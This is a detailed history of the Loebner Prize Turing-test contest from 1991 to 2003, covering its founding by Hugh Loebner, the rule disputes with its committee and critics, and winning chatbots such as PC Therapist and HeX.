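# The Loebner Prize, 1991–2019: history, rules and organizers of a Turing-test contest

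## How the prize was founded and what it offered

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, programs that converse in text, held every year from 1991 to 2019. Judges typed messages to hidden partners, some of them people and some programs, and the program they rated most human-like won its author a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer, paid for the prize. He also offered two larger one-time awards, of $25,000 and $100,000, for a program that could pass as human, but nobody won either.

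### Turing's test and ELIZA

The contest put into practice an idea from the English mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing proposed replacing the question of what thinking is with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber 1994), by a computer scientist who served as a referee at the first Loebner contest, explains the reasoning. It starts from the premise that we can judge intelligence only by behavior. People show their intelligence in conversation, so a machine whose conversation nobody can tell from a person's must count as intelligent. On this view, passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might converse in an unhuman way.

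Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play the game well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes (quoted in full in Shah 2009, *2008 Loebner Prize*). Such a machine would fool at least three questioners in ten. A questioner who guessed at random would be right half the time. The Dartmouth's *Loebner competition to test computers*, a student newspaper's preview of the 2000 contest, reversed the figure and gave the questioner only a 30% chance of being right. TechNewsWorld, covering the 2008 contest, treated 30% of judges fooled as the pass mark for the Turing test. Turing had offered the figure as a guess about the state of computing around 2000, so anyone who wanted to award money for passing would have to choose their own pass mark.

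Programs that could fool people for a few minutes came much sooner than that. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed ELIZA in 1965. The program was about 200 lines long, according to *Artificial stupidity*, Salon's 2003 article on the prize. ELIZA searched the user's message for trigger words and gave a stock reply tied to the word it found, or it turned the user's statement into a question by swapping the pronouns. A user who typed "I am worried about my exams" might get "Why are you worried about your exams?" The program needed no information about exams to do this, but the method failed easily. A sentence ending in "aren't you?" could come back with a garbled ending.

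Teaching notes from the University of Miami include a story about a company vice-president who thought he was typing to the story's narrator. When his own questions came back to him, he demanded to know why the narrator was being so snotty. The narrator took a while to convince him that he had been arguing with a computer. Shieber concluded that a test based on fooling people is remarkably easy to pass, which is a problem for a contest that offered money for fooling them.

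### Loebner, Epstein and the Cambridge Center

Loebner, a sociologist by training, ran Crown Industries of East Orange, New Jersey, which made brass fittings, folding table legs, portable dance floors and the posts and ropes used for bank queues. In a reply to Shieber that the *Communications of the ACM* printed in 1994, Loebner said the prize grew out of a program he planned but never wrote. In 1980 and 1981 he was in Boston on a one-year contract with the state of Massachusetts, working on databases for Univac computers, where he came across a Univac language called MACRO. A MACRO programmer defines strings of characters as tokens and writes subroutines, each headed by a pattern of tokens. When incoming text matches a pattern, its subroutine runs. Loebner thought this ideal for analyzing ordinary language and began to plan an AI system that would have to pass the Turing test.

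When the contract ran out, Loebner returned to his post as assistant director of computing at the University of Maryland Baltimore County, which was about to remove its own Univac. He never built the system. But while planning it, it had occurred to him that even if he succeeded, he would have nowhere to prove it, because, as he later told The Dartmouth, "there was no competition in which I could enter it."

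Robert Epstein, a psychologist who had worked under Loebner in Maryland, describes the origin of the prize in his chapter of Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009). In 1985, he writes, the two were walking to dinner in Manhattan when Loebner excitedly told him that the Turing test should become an annual contest. Epstein pressed him for details and eventually for money.

Writers have dated the prize's founding to 1988, 1989 or 1990, and setting it up spanned all three years. On December 30, 1988, Loebner wrote to Epstein authorizing him to go ahead. In a passage that Salon reprinted, he said there might one day be richer and more prestigious contests, "but gads, this will always be the oldest". In 1989 Epstein, by then executive director of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, established the competition there. Loebner pledged $100,000 in prize money, and Crown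 Industries contributed to expenses. A planning committee began to meet in January 1990. The contest's home page, Loebner Prize, also gives 1990 as the year Loebner agreed with the Center to underwrite the contest. The Dartmouth dates the idea itself to 1988 and has Loebner working in Boston at the time, which fits neither man's recollection.

The Cambridge Center was a Massachusetts non-profit that specialized in behaviorist psychology, which studies minds through observable behavior. Turing's test was a natural project for it because the test depends only on how a machine behaves. The Center also brought academic standing that Loebner, a maker of dance floors, could not have supplied alone. Its Prize Committee met every month or two for almost two years, first under the historian of science I. Bernard Cohen and then under the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Its members included the philosopher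 W. V. Quine and Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA, and the AI pioneer Allen Newell advised it. Grants from the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation covered the cost of running the first contest, in November 1991.

### Three reasons and two conditions

Loebner's 1994 reply gives three reasons for going ahead. The main one was to develop the Turing test itself. He wrote that AI researchers and philosophers had discussed the test for decades but no one had taken steps to carry it out. He called the 1991 contest the first formal trial of the test, but Shieber describes an earlier controlled experiment of the same kind. In it, psychiatrists read dialogues with real paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated one, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. In *Letters*, a response to the Salon article, Loebner (2003) calls the Turing test "one measure" of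 intelligence among others and the one that happened to interest him, though he expected that a program able to pass it would do well on the others too.

Loebner also wanted to advance AI. In high school he had believed that computers and robots should do all work, a philosophy he named "automated parasitism", and he still believed it decades later. "I'm in favor of 100 percent unemployment," he told the New York Times around the time of the first contest, as quoted by Gigamonkeys. The New Statesman reported the same goal in 2013. Loebner conceded that a society without work would need a fair way to share what the machines produced.

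Loebner's third reason was to conduct an experiment in sociology. Chaos theory describes systems in which a tiny disturbance can have enormous effects, such as a butterfly's wingbeat changing the weather on another continent. Loebner suspected that the field of AI was in such a state after years of talk about the Turing test, and that a small push from one person might have large effects.

Loebner gave the money on the condition that the Center hold a contest every year and award a prize each time, provided there was at least one entry. He thought a guaranteed award would attract entrants, because they would be competing against each other and not against somebody's idea of a perfect program. Shieber objected that a premature prize rewards shortcuts. He suggested that if someone had offered a prize for flight too early, inventors would have built better springs and neglected the airfoil.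 Loebner replied that this was why the prize had to be annual, since an entrant who knows there will be another contest next year has time to study airfoils. I think this answers only half of the objection, because a yearly prize leaves time for long-term work but also rewards the best shortcut every year.

Loebner's firmest requirement was that the contest be held every year. In his 2003 letter he denied micromanaging but said "rabid" fairly described his feelings about this requirement, which he noted the Prize Committee had accepted unanimously. According to Salon, he described another condition of the gift, that the rules be acceptable to both him and the Center. Under the rules he posted for 2006, a lone valid entry would win the medal and the money without a contest, and if nobody entered, the money would roll over and double the next year's award.

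### The three medals

A program only had to beat the other entries to win the yearly bronze medal. The medal came with $1,500 in 1991, and the committee meant to raise the sum every year, but in practice it rose and fell. Powers, in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (1998), gives the award as $2,000, as it was in 2003. Grand Text Auto's *It's That Time of Year Again* (2005) reports $3,000 for that year. In 2006 the winner's prize dropped back to $2,000, plus a $250 stipend for each of the four finalists. It returned to $3,000 in 2008 and reached $4,000 in 2011. The 2011 runners-up would also receive $1,000, $500 and $250, according to Loebner (2010), in *ANN*. The winner got $5,000 in 2012 and $4,000 in 2014.

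The gold medal came with the $100,000, and its terms changed the most. It was solid 18-carat gold, unlike Olympic gold medals, as Loebner enjoyed pointing out. Epstein and colleagues describe the committee's original plan, in which each judge would rank all the hidden conversation partners, both programs and people (called confederates), from most to least human-like. If a program's median rank equaled or beat that of a confederate in a test with no limits on topic, its author would win the full sum and the contest would end permanently. Read literally, this required a program to match only the least convincing confederate.

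Loebner wanted a harder test. In his 2001 message *Re: Turing Test question*, addressed to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, he recalls arguing for robotics as a criterion but failing to persuade the committee. After the committee resigned, he announced that the winning program would have to deal with sound and images as well as text. The AI community on Usenet, an early internet discussion network, protested so fiercely that he "just didn't have the strength to go for robotics". He justified the requirement by arguing that Turing had meant the test more broadly than people recognize, since the 1950 paper discusses buying sense organs for a machine. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that Loebner had set this requirement when he created the contest, and that a winning program must look and sound like a person. By Loebner's own account, he added the requirement later, and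 it concerned the input a program could handle rather than how it looked or sounded.

David Powers, a computer scientist at Flinders University in Australia and one of the contest's organizers, gives a different account, presenting the new condition as an answer to critics who found the Turing test too shallow. He links it to Harnad's argument that words mean nothing to a machine unless they connect to some experience of the world. Powers reasoned that if Harnad was right, the first program to pass in text should also be able to pass with sound and images, and that otherwise the second pass might come years after the first. In 1998 nobody had defined the audio-visual test. Powers proposed something like a kindergarten show-and-tell, in which the organizers would hand each contestant an object to examine and discuss.

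Other critics complained that a test with sound and images was no longer Turing's. Loebner responded by agreeing to a separate silver medal, worth $25,000, for passing a text-only test, which Powers calls "the straight Turing Test". Accounts differ on how many judges a program had to fool to win it. The International Herald Tribune in 2001 and TechNewsWorld in 2008 both said half, while IOL's *UK university holds AI test*, also from 2008, adds that the test would be longer.

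The contest's own rules set the threshold for the silver medal as a fixed number of judges. Loebner's *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal*, which he posted in October 2005, promises the medal "if the score is '2' or higher". Each of four judges would compare each program with a different human and divide 100 points between the two, and a program's score was the number of judges who gave it at least 51. The 2011 rules, which the linguist Dennis Baron quotes, offer the silver to any entry that "fools two or more judges comparing two or more humans". Both contests had four judges, so two judges were half the panel.

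On a panel of more than four judges, fooling two means fooling less than half. In 2008 the winning program fooled three of the twelve judges who questioned it, which would satisfy a rule requiring two but not one requiring half, and it received only the bronze medal. Under the 2011 rules, a silver medal would also have moved the contest on to the audio-visual level, where the prize was the gold medal and $100,000. According to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* page, none of the four finalists fooled any judges that year.

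## The 1991 contest in Boston and the restricted rounds to 1994

The first contest took place on November 8, 1991, at the Computer Museum in Boston, supported by grants that Shieber puts at $80,000. The Prize Committee that planned it included Dennett, Quine, Weizenbaum, Epstein, the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis, and H. McIlvaine Parsons of the research organization HumRRO, with Loebner and Newell as advisers. In a 1992 article reprinted in Epstein and colleagues, Epstein wrote that none of them had known what they were getting into and they sometimes debated small points for months without settling them.

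### Why the committee changed Turing's design

The committee rejected Turing's two-terminal design, with one machine and one person, because the result depends on the person as much as on the machine. A program paired with a dull or eccentric confederate has an easier task than one paired with a lively confederate. To treat several programs fairly, the organizers would have needed equally convincing confederates, and they doubted that any amount of testing beforehand could guarantee this. Pairs also made it hard to rank the programs, since each would compete only against its own confederate. The committee needed a ranking because Loebner required every contest to produce a winner.

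Turing had also not said how many judges a machine must fool. One judge's verdict seemed too little to justify a large cash prize, but the committee did not know whether ten would be enough, or a hundred. Epstein simulated contests on a computer using several rating methods from the social sciences, but the results were disappointing. The committee settled on a simpler method with help from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce. About ten judges would each converse at about ten terminals and then rank all the terminals from least to most human-like. According to Shieber, the program with the highest average rank would win, but Epstein says it was the highest median rank.

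Each judge also drew a line through the ranking to separate the supposed computers from the supposed humans. The line had no effect on the prize, but it recorded which terminals each judge had misidentified. The organizers told the judges that at least two terminals were human and at least two were programs, so each side of the line needed at least two.

In an invented example, three judges rank two humans (Ann and Ben) and three programs (P, Q and R) from 1, the least human-like, to 5, the most human-like.

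| Terminal | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (human) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Ben (human) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Program P | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Program Q | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Program R | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Ranks the judge calls human | 4 and 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 | |

Program P wins with the highest average of the three programs. Two of the three judges call it human, though on average it ranks below both people. Judge 2 makes one mistake, calling P human along with Ann and Ben. Judge 3 makes two mistakes. After calling Ben a computer, Judge 3 still has to put two terminals on the human side, and since Ann is the only human left, the other must be a program. In any contest with just two humans, a judge who follows the instructions and calls a human a computer must also call a program human.

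### One topic, and no "trickery or guile"

The committee expected any program to fail quickly if judges could talk about whatever they liked, and Newell was especially insistent on protecting the programs. The committee therefore limited each conversation to a single topic, posted beside the terminal, and required judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Entrants chose their own topics, which had to be ordinary ones, because detailed knowledge of a subject like moon rocks would make it obvious that a computer was responding. Referees, including Shieber, monitored the judges and confederates.

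Both restrictions were hard to define. The committee and referees considered allowing only what a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on an airplane. On the topic of Washington, DC, a judge could then ask whether the city had any zoos, but not "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" Asking whether there were many marmosets in Washington sounded odd. Asking about marmosets in the Washington zoo sounded fine, though one referee thought that question had left the topic of the city. On the evening before the contest, the committee was still debating whether a judge could ask what Michael Jordan wore if the topic was clothing, or whether that was a sneaky way to test the terminal on basketball.

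Doug Lenat, an AI researcher who was trying to give a computer common sense, objected to restricting the test at all. "The more you restrict the question," he told Discover (1992), "the harder it is to tell if something is actually intelligent." The museum advertised that it had received more than 130 requests for application materials, but Epstein told the magazine that few programs had entered beyond the six the committee accepted.

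The committee also argued for months over typing. Some members, especially Weizenbaum, thought it trivial for a program to imitate a human typist's pauses and misspellings. The committee let programmers choose whether their program would send its reply all at once or character by character, with errors and corrections. At least one confederate would use each method.

### The afternoon at the Computer Museum

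The organizers found judges and confederates through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability. Seibel (1992), who interviewed two of the applicants, reports in *Turing Test, Etc* that forty people answered. At their selection interviews, applicants typed to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half said they had been talking to a human. The ten judges were seven women and three men aged 19 to 48. They included an auto mechanic and a hypnotist, but nobody with expertise in computer science.

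The organizers had planned for six programs and four confederates. The programs ran on computers in five states and were connected to Boston by telephone line. The confederates sat in a back room of the museum, but their messages also went through the telephone network, so transmission errors would not reveal which terminals were programs. Shortly before the start, three of the confederates' rented computers failed to communicate with the judges' terminals. After almost two hours of repairs, the committee went ahead with two confederates, leaving eight terminals.

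Shieber writes that the committee also cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven to suit reporters' deadlines, but Epstein writes that the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes. The time stamps in the extracts they published fit the longer figure better. Ten judges each needed a turn at eight terminals, which takes at least ten rounds, or 70 minutes at seven minutes each. The time stamps span about an hour and three-quarters, so a seven-minute limit would have left long gaps between rounds.

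An audience followed the conversations on large screens while A. K. Dewdney, a columnist for *Scientific American*, commented. The museum's newsletter reported a crowd of almost 300, including 70 media representatives. Dennett warned them in his opening remarks that the contest was "still at the paper airplane stage", according to The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992).

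### Whimsical conversation

The judges ranked the two humans first and second. They rated Lisette Gozo, whose topic was women's clothing, the most human, ahead of Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare's plays. PC Therapist, a program by Joseph Weintraub of New York, came third with the topic "whimsical conversation". Weintraub won the bronze medal and $1,500. The next-ranked program, by Peter Colby and Kenneth Colby, the creator of PARRY, discussed problems in romantic relationships.

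Weintraub had the idea for PC Therapist in 1986 while playing with ELIZA, which he found repetitive. His program's conversations look much like ELIZA's, although Discover magazine credited it with working out the grammar of each sentence before choosing a reply. When the magazine congratulated the program on its win, it began its reply by repeating the congratulations in full, including the words "congratulations, PC". PC Therapist also had thousands of amusing quotations, which it could print when it had no relevant answer.

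One exchange from the contest shows how the chosen topic helped the program. A judge admitted to not understanding a question and remarked that a poet's whimsy differs from most people's. The program began its reply with "How do you know you can t say you understand the question" and then repeated the rest of the judge's sentence. When the judge asked, "Are you repeating me just for laughs?", it answered, "I'm sorry, I do sometimes repeat myself", and followed with a joke about a lost electronic organizer. By contrast, the program on dry martinis answered two questions in a row with "I really can't say. Oh well."

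Five of the ten judges thought PC Therapist was human. Two thought the same of the Colbys' program, and one of a program that imitated a second-grader. Three judges mistook Clay for a computer. She quoted long passages from memory, her replies arrived in bursts, and one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. In all, the judges were wrong in eight of their 60 verdicts on programs and three of their 20 verdicts on humans, roughly one in seven in each case.

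The published counts differ. The museum's newsletter reported that four of the six programs had fooled at least one judge, and that two judges had taken a human for a computer. Epstein and Shieber both list three programs and agree on how many judges each one fooled, so three is probably right. The number of judges who took Clay for a computer is less certain. Epstein's article, Shieber and Discover all give three, but Seibel gives two, as does a 1992 letter from Epstein to Lewis that Shieber quotes.

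Shieber thought the equipment failure had inflated the programs' success. With four confederates, a judge could have called two of them computers and still had two humans left, but with only two, a judge who called Clay a computer had to call a program human. Shieber estimated that this might explain one or two of the eight errors. Epstein replied in his letter that it could have happened in two cases at most. He pointed out that two judges had ignored the instructions and left only one terminal on the human side, and that three of the five judges who took PC Therapist for a person had ranked it above at least one confederate. Shieber answered that two cases were exactly his point, so by both men's estimates at least six of the errors had some other cause.

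Epstein thought PC Therapist might have won for the wrong reasons. It was the only program that imitated human typing well, and its topic cast it as a jester. People tolerate irrelevant remarks from jesters, as they do from young children and absent-minded professors. Epstein and a student looked for measurable features of the text that might explain the rankings, such as word length, sentence length and reading level, but found none.

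The audience was much harder to fool than the judges. Of the 77 people who handed in forms, only five labeled PC Therapist human, and only five took Clay for a computer. Epstein suggested that the audience did better because they could discuss the terminals, which the judges could not. Shieber wrote that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people, but audience members who claimed such expertise did no better than the rest.

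### Shieber's critique and Loebner's reply

Shieber attributed PC Therapist's success to its topic, whimsical conversation. He argued that this is a style, not a subject, and that in Weintraub's version it amounted to nonsense. An irrelevant answer is a visible failure in a program that talks about Burgundy wine, but in PC Therapist it passed as whimsy, so no answer could count against the program. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", because PARRY simulated a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists expect such patients to be unresponsive too. Weizenbaum had once mocked PARRY by offering his own model of an autistic patient, which never responded and needed only a typewriter with no computer attached.

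The ban on trickery also protected the program. At the press conference Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own entry as a program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which was also against the rules. Shieber did not blame Weintraub, who had found a loophole and in his view "heartily deserved to win".

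He blamed the committee, which had limited the subject of conversation without limiting what a program had to do. A tester can measure how well a program carries out a task, such as withdrawing money from a bank account, but conversation on a single subject, such as finance, can demand almost anything a person knows. A judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not tell whether the question was about Shakespeare or politics. The restrictions also defeated the purpose of Turing's test. Turing chose conversation because it can touch on any human activity, so passing for human on one subject under protective rules proves little.

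Shieber thought the prize was premature and compared it with the Kremer prize to show why. The British industrialist Henry Kremer established that prize in 1959, offering £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure eight. Paul MacCready's team won it in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor. Shieber thought the Kremer prize worked because it had a clear purpose and set a task just beyond what engineers could already do. In his story about springs and airfoils, the imagined flight prize begins in 1492, entrants build bigger springs every year, and after 25 years the head of the committee announces that flight has made little progress. After the Boston contest, Epstein had likewise said that AI had made little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber thought this only showed that a yearly contest cannot detect progress in the underlying science. He proposed replacing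 it with an occasional award for important discoveries, with a committee to choose the winners.

In his 1994 reply, Loebner argued that a yearly prize leaves time to develop airfoils, and he also defended early attempts to fly with springs. Mozart had complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna hurt his backside, and Loebner suggested that such attempts might have given coaches better suspension. He expected his prize to prove useful in unexpected ways too, because research often answers questions nobody set out to ask. He was not worried about primitive winners, because a weak program would encourage others to enter and beat it.

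Shieber had also made fun of a remark that *Computerworld* magazine attributed to Loebner, that people discussed AI but "nobody was doing anything about it". Loebner said the magazine had misquoted him and that he had meant only the Turing test. He counted Shieber's article as proof that the contest would advance the study of the test. The Boston contest had exposed problems with scoring and rules that decades of discussion had not settled, so this is a fair point about the test, but it does not show that the prize would produce better programs.

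### The rounds of 1992 to 1994

The second contest, held at the Cambridge Center on December 15, 1992, went as Shieber would have predicted. The number of programs fell from six to three. The committee had worried that Weintraub won the first contest because of the label on his terminal, and this time it favored programs with a clear subject. Weintraub entered under the topic "men vs. women", used the same strategy and won again, which Shieber summed up as "Bigger springs had prevailed." One year was hardly long enough to test Loebner's claim about airfoils, but the drop in entries was a poor sign for his hope that weak winners would attract challengers.

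The organizers moved the third contest, held in December 1993, to the San Diego offices of General Dynamics Electronic Systems and used eight members of the media as judges. The main account, Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993), has a heading dated January 12, 1993, but a note at its foot assigns it to the edition of January 12, 1994. The later date must be correct, because the article says the third contest took place "last month", and in December 1992 the second was under way in Massachusetts.

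Each judge held two conversations, one of ten minutes and one of eight, at each of eight terminals. Humans answered at five terminals and programs at three. Weintraub won for the third time, taking the $2,000 prize with a program on the topic "liberal or conservative". It still relied on ready-made jokes, including one that defined a conservative as a liberal "who was mugged the night before". The judge who received that joke called it trite and complained of getting no answer.

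Many of the journalists' mistakes were about the humans. Five of the eight judges took the confederate who discussed abortion for a program, and two misjudged the confederate on martial arts the same way. With five humans present, a judge could make this error without having to call a program human. The confederate on abortion had also behaved strangely, claiming to be pro-life, then admitting to being pro-choice and to having deceived the judge to have a good argument.

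A writer for American Heritage later recalled serving as a judge and always knowing "after just a couple of questions" whether a terminal was operated by a human. The writer described a pets program that claimed to have two cats. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University entered a pets program in San Diego that made the same claim, so the writer may well have judged that contest. If so, the writer's confidence is surprising given the panel's record.

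Education Week reported that Loebner had recently ordered 75 bronze medals, enough for 75 years of contests. The fourth contest, in 1994, still limited each program to one topic, and Epstein was still in charge. According to a first-person account of that contest, reposted as *Kingofark的人工智能启示录*, a program had to fool ten judges during three hours of unrestricted conversation to win the $100,000 prize.

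Thomas Whalen won in 1994, ending Weintraub's run of three victories. He later contributed a chapter, "A Computational Behaviorist Takes Turing's Test", to Epstein's book. In 1992, Epstein told Discover that an unrestricted contest was at least three to five years away. The contest became unrestricted in 1995, after the committee broke up in a dispute with Loebner over the rules.

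## Unrestricted conversation and a new host almost every year, 1995–2003

The Prize Committee broke up between the fourth contest, in 1994, and the fifth, in 1995. According to Salon, the members resigned soon after Shieber's critique appeared in the spring of 1994. But Dennett writes in his foreword to the book by Epstein and colleagues that he chaired the committee during the contest's second, third and fourth years, so the committee must have stayed for the 1994 contest. By the time it left, Loebner and Epstein were no longer speaking to each other.

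### Dennett's "school figures"

Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* gives Dennett's account of the break. He and the AI researcher Danny Bobrow had drafted new rules that required programs to qualify for the final. Dennett compared the qualifying exercises to the "school figures" of ice skating, set patterns that skaters traced to show their control. One exercise would have tested whether a program could work out what a pronoun refers to. In "Tom lent Bill a coat because he was cold", the grammar allows "he" to be either man, but a reader knows it is Bill. Another would have asked for an argument's unstated premise. "It's Sunday, so the bank is shut", for example, assumes that banks close on Sundays. ELIZA's trick of turning the user's words around is no help with either task. Only programs that did well would have gone on to the final, where they could entertain the audience.

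Dennett wanted entries from the best AI laboratories, but they stayed away because, as he wrote in his book *Brainchildren*, passing the Turing test took "too much Disney and not enough science". He told Salon that a team that had spent years on a program that really understood language would not risk losing to a hobbyist's trick. When Loebner rejected the proposal without serious discussion, Dennett thought he had to resign as chairman. Dennett added that Loebner would not even consider postponing the contest for a year or so to make it respectable.

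Loebner had made a yearly contest a condition of his gift. In his 2003 letter, he named Dennett among the organizers who had run contests with "no directions, instructions or supervision from me". That is hard to reconcile with Dennett's story unless Loebner meant only running a contest and not setting its rules, which needed his approval.

The school figures also put the guaranteed yearly award at risk. The contests of 1992 and 1993 had three programs each, and if none had qualified, the committee would have had to withhold the prize or give it to a program that had just failed. John Sundman, who wrote the Salon articles, objected because he thought Dennett was looking for a way to shut out everyone who did not come from a leading laboratory. Dennett came close to saying so when he wrote that the change would have eliminated all but the most serious hobbyists.

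### Minsky's $100

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to stop the contest. In 1995 he noticed a clause in the rules that allowed the prize to be revoked if someone used the term "Loebner Competition" without permission. According to Salon, he posted a message to two Usenet groups hoping that someone would break the rule and end an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". He offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke the prize, called the offer the "Minsky Loebner Prize Revocation Prize" and gave everyone permission to use that name in advertising.

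Loebner first answered that the best way to make him stop was to win. A few days later he argued that Minsky was a co-sponsor, because the contest would end when somebody won the gold medal and Minsky would then owe the winner $100. Loebner announced this in a press release and listed Minsky as a co-sponsor on his website. The argument stretches Minsky's terms, because he had promised the money for getting the prize withdrawn, not for winning it, but his permission to use the name made it awkward for him to object.

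Minsky was still objecting in 2002, when Neil Bishop, that year's organizer, asked whether he could honor Minsky's work at the contest. Minsky agreed, but told Bishop to warn Loebner to expect a libel suit unless Minsky's name came off the website. Sundman thought Minsky's 1995 message had made the prize disreputable in academic AI, and that by 1996 a graduate student at a leading department could hardly have admitted to wanting to win it.

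### The 1995 rules

Loebner dropped the topic limits and the ban on trick questions for the 1995 contest. The committee had planned an open-ended test only every fifth year or so. The 1995 contest was the fifth and fit that schedule, but Loebner made the change permanent. In *How to Hold a Turing Test Contest* (Loebner 2009), he criticized topic rules much as Shieber had, for rewarding a good choice of topic and for being hard to enforce.

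Loebner seems to have run the contests of 1995 to 1997 himself. In March 2003 he said he had directed three contests and observed the other nine held by then. The committee had run the first four, and outside hosts ran the five from 1998 to 2002, which leaves these three. In his contests, judges gave each hidden partner a numerical rating, and the program with the highest median won. He could not recall rejecting any program that worked at all. He always included at least one confederate, although he was confident that the same programs would have won without any, because they were so clearly not human.

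*How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) reports that the programs did considerably worse in 1995 than before. Judges could now type anything, even gibberish, but the panel had also changed. Unlike the lay judges of 1991, every judge in 1995 worked in the computer industry, most as journalists. Since both changes came in the same year, nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to the rules.

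Weintraub's PC Therapist won for the fourth time, even though it no longer had a topic label to excuse its irrelevant answers. When a judge asked, "Who is Muddy Waters?", the program did not recognize the blues singer's name and replied with a joke about drinking water.

Thomas Whalen, the 1994 winner, had more trouble adapting. His system, TIPS, answered questions about a particular subject from prepared information, which suited a contest with one topic per terminal. For 1995 he needed a character who would plausibly know very little, so he invented a university cleaner who could barely read and worked nights, and who therefore would not follow the news or watch prime-time television. Whalen also gave the cleaner a story about a boss who suspected him of stealing a radio, and hoped that judges would ask about it.

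Whalen's plan worked only when judges asked questions he had foreseen. One judge asked where the cleaner did his cleaning and whose office he cleaned, and got "What do you mean?" and "What?" When the judge asked, "where do you work?", the program named the university and the building. Whalen concluded that judges preferred their own subjects to any the program offered, and that they tolerated an irrelevant reply better than "I don't know". The judges agreed that his program had the clearest personality but did not give it credit for intelligence because of this. Hutchens considered TIPS more sophisticated than PC Therapist and reported that Whalen attributed finishing behind it to his refusal to use non sequiturs.

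### How Jason Hutchens won in 1996

Jason Hutchens, from Perth in Western Australia, entered two programs in the contest in New York on April 19, 1996, and described both in a paper he wrote before he knew the result. MegaHAL, which he entered for fun and expected to come last, generated sentences with a Markov chain, choosing each word at random in proportion to how often it had followed the previous two words in the training text. If "the cat" was followed by "sat" three times and by "ran" once, MegaHAL would choose "sat" with a probability of three in four. To make the output look like a reply, it favored sentences containing keywords from the user's message, after changing words such as "you" to "me". Hutchens trained it on transcripts of earlier Loebner contests.

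He meant to win with the other program, HeX, and gave himself February 1 to 29 to write it. He began by reading the transcripts of all previous contests to learn how judges behaved. They nearly always ended questions with a question mark, and most of their questions began with words like "what" or "where". Word-for-word repetition was the surest sign of a program, so he designed HeX never to use the same stored reply twice. He also made its replies long, because longer ones seemed more human.

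HeX tried several methods in a fixed order. It first looked for a keyword with an unused stored reply. If it found none, it checked for common tricks, such as arithmetic questions and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke. Next it had MegaHAL generate a sentence, which it used only if the sentence passed checks such as containing at least two of the judge's keywords. If that failed, HeX cut a phrase out of the judge's message and put it into one of hundreds of templates. For example, it could answer "What is a glooble?" with "I don't know what a glooble is", which sounds like an honest answer but requires no knowledge of the word. As a last resort, it replied that the judge's grammar was bad.

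Hutchens also gave HeX a personality. He had read an article by Charles Platt, a confederate in the 1994 contest, who thought the judges had rated him the most human because he was irritable and openly rude. Hutchens modeled HeX on himself, an Australian complaining about the cold, so that its stored replies would all sound like the same person.

HeX won. Hutchens had written that if a program built in a month could beat systems that had taken years, something was wrong with the contest. The month slightly understates the work, since MegaHAL, the most complicated part, already existed. But the win supports his complaint and shows that shortcuts still worked after the move to unrestricted conversation. Judges could ask anything, but they tended to ask the same kinds of thing, and Hutchens could use the transcripts to prepare for them.

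He predicted in his paper that the contest would never attract a serious entry and would remain an annual show for the media. He thought the Turing test itself was inadequate because it depends on fooling people, which can be very easy. But he also thought a program that could pass Turing's original test would be very valuable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that passing is easy. The programs did poorly against the 1995 judges, which suggests that fooling people was easy only when judges were unprepared or had to play along.

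He also had practical complaints: judges had too little time with each partner, and the requirement to handle sound and images put the grand prize so far out of reach that it removed the main reason to enter. He objected, too, that judges could watch each message as it was typed, so HeX had to imitate pauses and typing errors, which had nothing to do with language. Loebner defended this arrangement by asking why organizers who hid a confederate's typing errors should not also correct the spelling, grammar and logic.

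### From Sydney to Surrey

From 1998 the contest moved between outside hosts. The winners come from the Loebner Prize home page.

| Year | Host or organizer | Winner | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Loebner | Joseph Weintraub | PC Therapist |
| 1996 | Loebner, in New York | Jason Hutchens | HeX |
| 1997 | Loebner | David Levy | Converse |
| 1998 | Flinders University, in Sydney | Robby Garner | Albert One |
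| 1999 | Flinders University, in Adelaide | Robby Garner | Albert One |
| 2000 | Dartmouth College | Richard Wallace | ALICE |
| 2001 | Science Museum, London | Richard Wallace | ALICE |
| 2002 | Institute of Mimetic Sciences, Atlanta | Kevin Copple | Ella |
| 2003 | University of Surrey | Juergen Pirner | Jabberwock |

Flinders University organized two contests in Australia. The 1998 round probably took place at the Powerhouse Museum in Sydney, which the home page lists among the venues. Powers presented his paper on the prize at a conference in the city between January 11 and 17 that year, and messages about the result were circulating by January 16. Powers wrote in the paper that half the panel were now AI experts, so ELIZA-like tricks would not be enough to win the silver medal. The next contest was at Flinders, and overseas contestants took part over the internet, according to The Dartmouth.

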